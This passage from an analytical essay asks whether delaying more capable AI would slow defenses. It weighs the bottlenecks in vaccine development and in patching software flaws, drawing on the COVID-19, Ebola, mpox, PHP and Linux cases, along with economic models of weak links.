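Existing AI has removed much of that risk, at least for binders. Biohub, a research organization, reports that its ESMFold2 program let researchers finish a computer search for binders against five targets in days instead of several months. The Claude models took one or two days. If current tools take two days and a future model would take none, a response that starts while that model is delayed loses two days, however long the delay lasts.

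The bigger danger is that current tools might fail altogether. In Anthropic's experiment, the tools found no binder for one of the 15 measurable targets. If, as a very rough guess, they would fail against one new pathogen in 15, and a better model would succeed but arrive a year late, the average loss would be 365 ÷ 15, or about 24 days. That is twelve times the loss from slower design. This estimate may be too pessimistic for vaccines, because scientists can often base a vaccine on a virus's surface protein without designing a binder.

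Scientists can also do some of the work before the pathogen appears. In Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained*, from June 2026, University of Cambridge researchers describe testing a new type of vaccine, designed entirely by AI, in people for the first time. The hope is that such vaccines could protect against future viruses as well as existing ones. In *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don't yet exist?*, Gavi discusses this possibility with a vaccinologist who has started an AI company.

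In biology, a delay to AI capability could do the most harm by holding back broad vaccines, which protect against a whole family of viruses. Designing one is harder than copying a protein from a known virus, few good candidates exist, and trials could start long before an outbreak. If a better model could design such a vaccine, delaying the model by a year might also delay the vaccine by a year, provided someone paid for the trials. That funding is far from certain, since the Bundibugyo virus went without a licensed vaccine even after it had killed people.

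## Do emergencies remove the limits, and do ready defenses then pay off?

The Bundibugyo virus went nineteen years without a licensed vaccine, but the United States authorized two vaccines against COVID-19 within a year of the virus's genome becoming public. If emergencies can speed up testing, approval and production this much, slow uptake in ordinary years is a poor guide to how quickly defenses would be adopted in a crisis. Design could then become the stage that holds up the others, and delaying AI would do more harm than one would expect from the backlogs.

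### From a genome to a vaccine in 343 days

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein that changes shape as they enter. A vaccine tends to work better if it trains the immune system on the shape the spike has before this change. In 2017 a team including Barney Graham of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the structural biologist Jason McLellan showed how to hold the spike of the MERS virus, a deadly coronavirus, in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is stiff. The idea came from similar work on another respiratory virus, published in 2013. Graham's group was also working with Moderna, an American company that makes messenger RNA vaccines.

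On January 10, 2020, Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, published the genome of the new coronavirus, which Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced. Within three days, Moderna and the NIH had settled the design of their vaccine, including the two prolines. The other stages took the rest of the year.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | January 10 to January 13 | 3 |
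| First batch, safety checks and permission to test it in people | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Early trials, and preparation for the large one | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the application | July 27 to November 30 | 126 |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | November 30 to December 18 | 18 |

About 30,000 people took part in the large trial. By the main analysis, 196 of them had fallen ill with COVID-19, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were about the same size, the vaccine had prevented about 94 percent of cases (1 − 11/185). Pfizer and the German company BioNTech started a large trial of a similar vaccine on the same day as Moderna, and the FDA authorized theirs a week earlier, on December 11.

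An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved three days out of 343, less than 1 percent. This is an extreme version of the Amdahl's law example, and it happened in an emergency, with governments trying to speed up every stage.

But vaccine design took three days only because researchers had spent years learning how to stabilize spike proteins. That earlier work was upstream too, and someone who looked only at 2020 would miss its value. Delaying it by a year probably wouldn't have mattered, because the MERS result would have appeared in 2018, still in time. With a three-year delay, it would have come too late for the pandemic. People would still have had vaccines, since AstraZeneca's used an unmodified spike, but that vaccine prevented only about 70 percent of cases in its first pooled analysis.

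A bad design choice can waste far more time than a slow design process. CureVac, another German company, also made a messenger RNA vaccine with the two prolines, but unlike Moderna and BioNTech it did not chemically modify the RNA. In its large trial the vaccine prevented only about 48 percent of cases, and the company withdrew it in 2021. Many scientists blame the unmodified RNA, though new variants of the virus may have contributed. A better model that predicted the failure would have saved CureVac more than a year. As with ordinary drugs, AI could help more by choosing candidates that work than by designing them faster.

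### What emergency use authorization shortened

The FDA ordinarily needs convincing evidence from well-controlled trials that a vaccine is safe and works before licensing it. Congress created an emergency route in 2004. After the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it, the FDA can authorize an unapproved product under four conditions. The disease must be serious or life-threatening. The evidence must make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". Its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate, approved alternative can be available.

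The FDA set a higher standard than "may be effective" for COVID-19 vaccines because millions of healthy people would take them. In guidance from June and October 2020, it told companies to expect to show at least 50 percent protection in a large trial, and it asked for safety data covering a median of two months after the last dose. The safety request affected the timetable. Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked, but applied for authorization on November 20, once it had the two months of data.

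The emergency route mainly shortened the review. The FDA took 21 days to authorize Pfizer's vaccine and 18 to authorize Moderna's, whereas even a priority review for a license normally takes about eight months. Pfizer got its license in August 2021, eight months after authorization, and Moderna in January 2022. The gaps between authorization and license probably overstate the time saved, because neither company needed a license urgently once it could supply the vaccine.

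The emergency route did not make volunteers catch COVID-19 any sooner. Moderna planned its main analysis for when 151 people in the trial had fallen ill. If nearly all of them are in the placebo group, the waiting time is roughly

months of waiting = cases needed ÷ (people in the placebo group × share who fall ill each month).

Suppose 15,000 people receive the placebo and 0.5 percent of them fall ill each month. That is 75 cases a month, so reaching 150 cases takes about two months. If only 0.05 percent fall ill each month, it takes twenty. (Both rates are illustrative.) Moderna and Pfizer got their results quickly partly because the United States had a severe autumn wave of infections. An emergency can therefore shorten this kind of trial, but only by making the disease common. Nobody can finish such a trial before an outbreak because too few people would fall ill.

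Regulators could have considered a faster method, the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for chance exposure. Campaigners proposed such trials early in 2020, but the first study to infect volunteers with the new virus didn't begin until March 2021, in Britain, and its purpose was to find a suitable dose of virus. Challenge trials use young, healthy people, so they would have provided little evidence of how well a vaccine protects the old. Still, governments could have relaxed this one downstream limit further and chose not to.

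### What public money shortened

Authorization is of little use without doses. A company usually waits for trial results before mass-producing a vaccine, since most candidates fail. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid companies to start production while the trials were still running, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away. It gave Moderna about $955 million for development, including the large trial, and agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own trial and factories. The government promised to buy 100 million doses from it for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorized them, so Pfizer was sure of a buyer but still bore the risk that the vaccine would fail.

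The emergency authorization can get credit for time that this money saved. Suppose that trials finish at the end of month 11 and that building up production takes nine months. An ordinary review takes eight months, and an emergency review takes one. With public money, manufacturers can start building up production in month 3 instead of after the review. All these numbers are illustrative.

| | Production starts after the review | Production starts during the trials |
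|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | Large supply in month 28 | Large supply in month 19 |
| Emergency review | Large supply in month 21 | Large supply in month 12 |

In the table, emergency review saves seven months and the money saves nine, each with or without the other. Neither alone produces a supply within a year. With real vaccines, the two effects overlapped more, because the money also paid for trials big enough to satisfy the FDA.

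Emergency funding did not always give companies the know-how to manufacture a vaccine. The government promised the American company Novavax $1.6 billion in July 2020, about as much as it agreed to pay Moderna for doses. Novavax's vaccine prevented about 90 percent of cases in trials reported in the first half of 2021. But the company struggled to show that its factories were all making the same product to the same standard, and the FDA did not authorize the vaccine until July 2022. Because manufacturing held Novavax back throughout the worst of the emergency, a better protein-design model would not have helped, although AI for controlling production might have.

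### The value of a vaccine in 100 days

Vaccines saved millions of lives even though they took eleven months to arrive. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the virus's spread to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it without vaccines. Using official death counts, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year from December 8, 2020, which they give as the date of the first dose outside a trial.

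Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many more deaths an earlier vaccine would have prevented. In their model, vaccination starts 100 days after scientists publish the genome, about 230 days sooner than it did. This prevents a further 8.3 million deaths, mostly in lower-middle-income countries. If extra investment in factories and health systems also gets more people vaccinated sooner, the total rises to about 11 million.

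The biggest assumption is that a working vaccine exists on day 100. Day 100 was April 19, 2020, 34 days after the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine and three months before the large trial began. To vaccinate the public then, governments would have had to skip that trial or already know enough from closely related vaccines to trust a new one. CEPI favors the second approach and wants developers to test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, and to keep trial sites and factories ready. The model also can't predict how people would have behaved. If they had abandoned masks and distancing as soon as vaccination began, some of the 8.3 million might have died anyway.

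Each day sooner was worth an average of about 36,000 lives (8.3 million ÷ 230 days), though the number varies with the state of the epidemic. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* models Rio de Janeiro and estimates that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25 percent faster would have averted about 15,100 deaths. With a 30-day head start, the figure rises to about 31,700, or 45 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have followed the start of vaccination.

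These numbers can support either side of the argument about delaying AI. At 36,000 lives a day, if weaker tools had added a month to the design stage, about a million more people would have died. But the tools of 2020 took three days, so a perfect design model could have saved at most about 110,000 lives by working faster. Saving nearly all of the 8.3 million lives depended on shortening the other 340 days. By the readiness formula, a 3 percent yearly chance of such a pandemic makes a 100-day vaccine worth about 250,000 expected lives a year, but most of that can't be credited to a model that supplies only the design.

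### Ebola: nine years between monkeys and people

In 2005 a team led by Steven Jones of Canada's public health agency reported that a single shot of an experimental vaccine had protected monkeys against Ebola. Development then stalled because Ebola outbreaks were small and rare, they happened in poor countries, and no large drug company saw a market. Researchers did not begin testing the vaccine systematically in people until October 2014, when an epidemic was already under way in West Africa.

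The work then sped up. Several countries ran early trials at once, the drug company Merck took over development, and a large trial started in Guinea in March 2015. The researchers vaccinated the contacts of each new patient, and the contacts of those contacts, either immediately or three weeks later. In the group vaccinated immediately, nobody fell ill with Ebola ten or more days after vaccination. An interim analysis in July showed that the vaccine worked, less than a year after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. But by the time the trial began, more than 10,000 people had died and the epidemic was already shrinking.

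This is strong evidence that a delay at the design stage can do little harm. If the monkey study had come out in 2006 instead of 2005, the wait that followed would have been a year shorter, and West Africa would have got the vaccine no later. A few million dollars for early human trials in, say, 2008 would have done far more good than a faster design.

The same vaccine also shows the value of those trials. On August 1, 2018, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak in its east, and health workers began vaccinating people a week later. The vaccine was still unlicensed, but it had worked in people and there were doses in storage. More than 300,000 people received it over the next two years. The outbreak still killed about 2,300 people, largely because violence and distrust kept health workers away from those at risk.

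### Mpox: an approved vaccine in the wrong place

When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread to many countries in 2022, the United States already had a vaccine. The FDA had approved it against both diseases in 2019, and the government had paid for its development because it feared a smallpox attack. But an older stockpile of at least 20 million doses had expired. Most of the replacement was in Denmark, much of it as bulk vaccine that the manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, had not yet put into vials.

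About 786,000 finished doses were also waiting there. They came from a new filling line that European regulators had cleared but the FDA had not. The FDA inspected the line and released the doses in late July, about ten weeks after the first American case of the outbreak. In the meantime, men queued at city clinics that ran out of vaccine within hours.

On August 9 the FDA used an emergency authorization to increase the number of vaccine doses without any more production. It let clinics inject a fifth of the normal dose into the skin instead of under it, so one vial could serve up to five people. New cases began to fall in August, but many men at risk had already cut down on sexual partners, so the vaccine doesn't account for the whole decline.

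Officials could have avoided those ten weeks of delay by inspecting the line, filling more vials and keeping them in America beforehand. No advance in vaccine design would have shortened the delay.

### Hydroxychloroquine: plenty of stock, no benefit

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for some patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Companies had donated millions of doses to the national stockpile, and doctors knew the drugs' side effects. Few treatments could have been readier in terms of production and supply. The evidence that the drugs helped came from laboratory experiments and small, weak studies.

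Then the British RECOVERY trial compared about 1,560 patients given hydroxychloroquine with about 3,150 given usual care. After four weeks, 27 percent of the first group had died, against 25 percent of the second. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15. For eleven weeks, the low legal bar had allowed doctors to treat patients with a drug that didn't work and given people less reason to join trials that could have shown this.

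RECOVERY also tested dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s. On June 16, less than 100 days after the trial enrolled its first patient, the researchers announced that the drug reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They got a result this quickly because British hospitals enrolled thousands of patients into one simple trial within weeks. American hospitals had far more patients but spread many of them across studies too small to show whether a treatment worked.

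So a trial can be run quickly in an emergency instead of being skipped. This matters for AI because better models will generate more drug candidates in the next pandemic, some of them very plausible. Without a trial like RECOVERY, an emergency authority will find it hard to tell effective drugs, like dexamethasone for COVID-19, from ineffective ones like hydroxychloroquine.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

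Software had its own emergency on October 21, 2026, when the developers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites, released urgent fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A team at Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, independently found both flaws weeks later, using the same OpenAI model along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif said that it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

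PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an audit in 2024. They couldn't agree on a fix because every option risked breaking existing websites, slowing them down or forcing changes on outside programmers. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had other work. According to the PHP Foundation's statement, quoted by Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, work on a fix had "to stall and restart repeatedly over months".

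Calif's report of August 11 made the danger clear, and the fix became the security team's top priority, but it still took 71 days. Finding the flaw again, with proof of what it could do, is what got people to fix it, so finding and fixing were not quite the separate stages that supporters of delay describe. Had such models arrived a year later, the flaw might have stayed unfixed for most of another year. But even after everyone agreed the fix was urgent, the slow step was still writing one that a handful of specialists could vouch for.

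*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes a model of cooperation that broke down in the last days. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, rumors spread, and a distributor released the fix before everyone else, which let attackers study it. Somebody had known about the flaws even before that release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on October 17, four days before the patches.

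Website owners used stopgaps until the proper defense was ready. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, began filtering out attacks at 3:02 a.m. UTC on October 21, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). This protected its customers without their having to install anything. Other owners took hundreds of sites offline, and dozens of government agencies issued warnings, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). Like masks and school closures in 2020, these measures reduced the danger in the meantime, and they didn't require better AI.

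Urgency helped less with badly maintained servers. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the first day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the fix. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15 percent) on old versions that the developers no longer fix. Cisco's security researchers estimated that around half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Mass attacks had not followed when SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The owners of those systems may have been lucky, or attackers may be slower than people feared.

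### Hiring a thousand people, and breaking things

Bank of America eased part of the problem by paying for more workers. Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*, reports that the bank brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help fix flaws that Mythos and other models had found. They joined some 3,000 technical staff already doing this work, so the workforce grew by a third within about three months. The chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said he had worried that the bank couldn't otherwise fix everything fast enough. He put the cost at more than $200 million, but CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), a Chinese trade report, notes that this total includes work on money-laundering controls and that he did not give separate figures.

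Few organizations can do the same. A town council doesn't have the money, and PHP's developers could not have hired a thousand people who understood its internals, because there aren't that many. Alspach (2026) reports in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies could still take weeks or months to install a patch six months after Mythos Preview appeared. An Accenture executive told Alspach that about 80 percent of his conversations with clients were at first about patching faster, but by October about 80 percent were about rethinking their whole approach, such as working out which flaws an attacker could reach.

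Patching faster has its own dangers. In mid-November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and a classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefly stopped flights nationwide. According to three people who spoke to The Washington Sun, bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws were to blame (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Microsoft had fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, up from about 170 a year earlier.

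That explanation is plausible for some of the failures and doubtful for others. The FAA said workers replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable had flooded an old system with data, which has nothing to do with patching a flaw. Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, either of which may have involved a security fix. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, as saying "no one has fully explained anything".

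More patches would cause more failures even if nobody rushed. Suppose, for illustration, that one patch in 1,000 causes a serious outage. With 170 patches a month, we would expect an outage about every six months, and with 1,400, more than one a month. If engineers also test less carefully, so that one patch in 200 goes wrong, 1,400 patches would cause about seven outages a month. James Lindsay argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* that a delayed flight is worth accepting to prevent far worse attacks. He is probably right about flaws that attackers are about to use, but it is less clear that hurrying to fix hundreds of minor flaws is worth the risk of an outage.

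### How ready a defense has to be

The cases differ mostly in how far someone had taken the defense before the alarm.

| Crisis | What people had beforehand | Time from the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2020 | A way to stabilize the spikes of related viruses | 11 months to authorization |
| Ebola, 2014 | A vaccine that had worked in monkeys | 7 months to a large trial |
| Ebola, 2018 | A vaccine that had worked in people, with doses in storage | 1 week to the first vaccinations |
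| Mpox, 2022 | An approved vaccine, with too few usable doses at home | 10 weeks to the release of 786,000 doses |
| PHP, 2026 | A known flaw and no agreed fix | 10 weeks to a patch |

The alarm means the release of the genome for COVID-19, the declaration of an international emergency for Ebola in 2014, the declaration of the outbreak for Ebola in 2018, the first American case for mpox, and Calif's report for PHP. With so few cases and such different diseases, the times are only a rough guide. But there is a big difference between the time for a vaccine that had worked in monkeys and the time for the same vaccine after it had worked in people and been stockpiled. A license would have added little in 2018, since the authorities were willing to use the vaccine without one.

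Emergencies brought money and attention, and they let people run stages in parallel that normally run in sequence. They cut regulatory review from months to weeks. They did not increase the number of specialists in PHP's engine or in vaccine manufacturing, and they did not remove the need to wait for evidence. When people acted without that evidence, as with hydroxychloroquine, patients sooner received a drug that did not work against COVID-19.

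In the vaccine cases, design did not become the slow stage once the other limits loosened. Designing the COVID-19 vaccine took three days, and the Ebola and mpox vaccines existed years before anyone needed them in large numbers. A one-year delay to any of these designs would have changed little, provided the delay came early. That fits the argument that delaying AI capability does little harm, but in all these cases scientists knew how to design a vaccine that worked.

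HIV is the main counterexample. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments have since spent billions of dollars, patients and activists have pressed regulators to move faster, and researchers have built trial networks that can enroll thousands of people. Four decades later, no large trial has produced a vaccine good enough to license. The virus mutates quickly and hides the parts of its surface that antibodies would need to reach, and nobody has found a design that overcomes this. If the next pandemic virus resembled HIV in this respect, money and emergency powers could remove the delays at every later stage, but people would still be waiting for a design. Delaying an AI that could supply one would then delay the vaccine by nearly as long.

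## How fast the limiting stage changes, compared with the length of a delay

Design has been the limiting stage for an HIV vaccine for four decades, but in other cases the limiting stage changes within months. In the first example of a defense pipeline, faster patching raised throughput only to 50 fixes a month, because installation then became the slowest stage. If the company's engineers can patch 120 and its customers learn to install 120, throughput rises to 80, the most the analysts can confirm. If the analysts can confirm 120 as well, throughput rises to 100, the number of flaws the researchers find. A better model for finding flaws would raise the number of fixes only at that point, because discovery would then be the limiting stage.

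The harm from a delay therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and how soon an earlier stage becomes the limiting one again.

### How long a backlog lasts when fixing speeds up

In the earlier example, a backlog of 5,000 flaws kept engineers busy for 50 months after researchers stopped finding new ones, because the engineers fixed a steady 100 a month. Suppose instead that their capacity doubles every six months, which is growth of about 12.25 percent a month. They fix 100 flaws in the first month, 112 in the second and 126 in the third. After *n* months the total is

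100 × (1.1225ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.1225.

This reaches 5,000 when 1.1225ⁿ = 7.125, which gives *n* ≈ 17 months.

| Month | Flaws engineers can fix that month | Total they could have fixed so far | Left in the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4,900 |
| 6 | 178 | 817 | 4,183 |
| 12 | 356 | 2,450 | 2,550 |
| 17 | 635 | 5,003 | 0 |
| 24 | 1,425 | 12,249 | 0 |

A 12-month halt to finding flaws still delays no fixes, since half the backlog remains when it ends. A two-year halt leaves customers without about 7,250 fixes by month 24, because the engineers could have fixed about 12,250 flaws by then but had only 5,000 to work on.

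The result depends more on how fast capacity grows than on the size of the backlog. Doubling the backlog to 10,000 would add only about five months.

| Time for fixing capacity to double | How long the backlog of 5,000 lasts |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 months |
| 6 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 31 months |
| Never | 50 months |

Existing models would keep finding flaws while better ones were delayed. If they found 1,000 a month, engineers whose capacity doubled every six months would not run out of work until month 34. In that case, better models could arrive almost three years late without reducing the number of fixes.

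The loss from a halt can also appear after the halt ends. If researchers stop for 12 months and then resume at 1,000 a month, the engineers run out of backlog in month 29 instead of month 34. By then they would be working 25 times as fast as at the start, which would be hard for any team to achieve.

A more serious problem is that the engineers may be speeding up because of AI. Suppose their capacity would double every six months with new models but only every twelve months without them. In the first year of a delay, they would fix about 1,680 flaws instead of 2,450. Customers would get 770 fewer fixes even though thousands of flaws were still waiting. A long backlog therefore shows that customers lose nothing if flaws are found later, but delaying AI could still slow the fixes.

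### From too few doses to too few takers

American COVID-19 vaccination is a well-measured case of a limit that moved quickly. The first people outside trials received their doses on December 14, 2020, and for the next few months appointments were hard to get. These are approximate seven-day averages for 2021:

| Date | Doses given per day |
|---|---|
| Around January 20 | 0.9 million |
| Mid-April (the peak) | 3.4 million |
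| Mid-May | 2 million |
| Early June | 1 million |
| Early July | 0.5 million |

Until April, supply limited the pace of vaccination. The number of doses given per day nearly quadrupled in twelve weeks as factories produced more and states opened more clinics. By April 19 every adult in the country was eligible, and clinics then began to run out of people who were keen to be vaccinated.

The falling numbers alone don't prove that demand had become the limit. Regulators had paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days from April 13 over rare blood clots, which removed some supply and may also have put people off. But most Americans were getting the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which were plentiful. Some states stopped ordering all the doses the federal government had set aside for them, and on May 4 the White House said it would offer the unordered doses to other states.

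An official who judged in January 2021 that production was the limit on vaccination in the United States would have been right for about three months. After that, a faster way to make vaccine would have done little for Americans, though it could have done a great deal for people in poorer countries, where the shortage of doses remained the limit for much of the year.

The limiting stage moved downstream, from making doses to persuading people to take them. It did not move back to design, so this is not a case where other stages caught up and made a delay in design harmful.

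### The Linux kernel in 2026

In software, at least in open-source projects, the limiting stage shifted during 2026 from finding flaws to checking them, patching them and installing the patches. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and all Android phones, gives an idea of how long the shift back might take. Linus Torvalds, who oversees Linux, publishes a test version about once a week, and the size of each version shows how many changes developers are making.

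In May, LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026) quoted Torvalds as suspecting that AI tools were behind an unusual number of patches, a pattern that began with the previous version. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reported that he also found AI was making the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable. By August he was calling oversized test versions a "new normal", according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. In September, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) described maintainers who could barely keep up.

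The first sign of improvement came on November 8. In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) passed on Alexei Starovoitov's claim that fixes in bpf were now arriving faster than new reports. Starovoitov maintains bpf, the part of the kernel that lets small programs run safely inside it. Torvalds thought the trend might be starting to reverse, but he warned readers "don't hold your breath" and thought most other areas had not reached that point.

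The Register reported in a headline that Torvalds saw signs the "patch flood has peaked" (cited in Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*), which is not quite what he wrote. If fixes outnumber reports, the backlog is shrinking, but developers may need a large number of patches to shrink it. The test versions stayed large. Torvalds called the one released two weeks later enormous (González, 2026, *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4*), and the next was also bigger than usual for its stage (sk, 2026, *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released*). Some of the volume may be unrelated to AI, because developers expect this version to receive long-term support and so have a reason to get their work into it (Rudra, 2026, *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*).

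If Starovoitov is right, one part of Linux, bpf, went from overload to a shrinking backlog in about six months. When that backlog is gone, finding flaws will again be the limiting stage there. But bpf may be unusual, because Starovoitov is credited with 40 of the changes in the November 8 version, and few projects have a maintainer who can do that much. Capacity can also fall. A reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code gave up that role because of the time wasted on poor AI-written patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

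Many fixes in the late-November version were for code that runs only after an error, which sk says language models are good at checking. Bugs in such code seldom affect anyone. If AI tools are increasingly finding these bugs, current models may be running out of serious flaws they can find in Linux, and a better model might be needed to find the rest. The trend could equally mean that few serious flaws are left.

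The assumption that patching capacity doubles every six months is too slow for Microsoft and much too fast for the volunteers who received Glasswing's findings. Microsoft's October update fixed about eight times as many flaws as the one a year earlier, which amounts to doubling every four months. At that growth rate, the backlog of 5,000 would last less than 14 months. The volunteers patched about 90 flaws a month until early September and about 100 a month after that.

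New models could also move the limiting stage further downstream again. Hendrix and Faler cite a report that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, warned in mid-November of a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months. Fixes might then fall behind bug reports even in bpf.

### A shorter deadline for patches

Anthropic cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, which is partly a bet that flaws can be fixed faster. It cites the rising rate of rediscovery, and also that the 90-day norm dates from a time when people wrote fixes without AI models, which can now help.

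The two reasons have different implications for a delay. If models help people write fixes, patching is becoming faster and discovery could soon be the limit again. Rediscovery gives maintainers less time before someone else finds the flaw, but it isn't evidence of how fast they can work.

A deadline also doesn't measure how fast flaws are actually fixed. Anthropic admits that some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are past their deadline and still unpublished, and it is giving those projects another 30 days. It expects the shorter window to put more pressure on maintainers, so it will send patches where it can and agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. The policy exempts findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. For software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, Anthropic will negotiate a timetable with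 the supplier, so it evidently doesn't expect the limiting stage to change there within 30 or 45 days.

### Weak links in economic growth

Economists who study growth have a general argument for expecting limits to persist. Charles Jones of Stanford points out that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). The tasks that computers can't do, which Jones calls weak links, limit the value of the tasks they can do.

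Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a model in which every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of one leaves total output finite. It is a gentler version of the rule that the slowest stage sets the throughput. For two stages with capacities *x* and *y*, one case of their formula is

output = 1 ÷ (1/*x* + 1/*y*).

Suppose discovery has a capacity of 1,000 and fixing a capacity of 100. Output is then about 91, and doubling discovery raises it to only 95. But if fixing also reaches 1,000, output is 500, and doubling discovery raises it to 667. Better discovery adds 5 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second. The loss from delaying it therefore grows steadily as fixing improves, instead of appearing suddenly on the day the backlog runs out. (The capacities are illustrative, and output here is an index of protection, not a count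 of fixes.)

Historical evidence gives the model some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks rather than from improving them at tasks they already did. The equivalent for defense would be using AI for checking, patching and installing. The estimate is rough because they identified which tasks businesses had automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic", and the paper is a preliminary draft.

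They project that if AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth will reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project that growth will explode, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains won't come until people have automated the vast majority of weak links.

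Others expect weak links to stop limiting growth sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) questions whether bottlenecks would last when there is so much to gain from removing them, since keeping them in place might take widespread and lasting regulation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

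*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that human checking of AI's work could remain a bottleneck after the others are gone. Even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent left to human oversight would limit the pace of the whole. Similarly, curl's maintainers spend far longer deciding whether a flaw is real than fixing it.

These arguments all concern whole economies over decades. They are a reason to doubt that every downstream stage will speed up at once, but we can't use them to predict whether a particular company will clear its backlog next spring.

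### Limits that hardly move for years

Some stages of defense have barely sped up since the 1950s. The large American trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine began in April 1954 and reported its results in April 1955. The government licensed the vaccine the same day, so even then approval could take hours. Moderna's large COVID-19 vaccine trial was faster mainly because the disease was so common. With a rarer disease, researchers today might wait as long as Salk's colleagues did, or longer.

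Public trust can be just as slow to change. About 62 percent of Americans had completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. By May 2023, after two more winters of the disease, about 70 percent had. Only about 17 percent had taken the booster redesigned for the Omicron variant, which had been available since September 2022.

Old industrial equipment is another case. Suppose factories and water plants keep their control systems for 20 years and replace a twentieth of them each year. Five years from now, three quarters of today's systems would still be running. Many would have flaws that nobody can easily patch, so finding more of those flaws would protect few people.

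These examples support the view that delay does little harm, but the equipment example also shows how slow uptake can make a delay worse. If a better model would have removed flaws from new control systems before they left the factory, a year's delay puts one system in twenty into service with those flaws, which may remain for two decades.

### Two months, two years or ten

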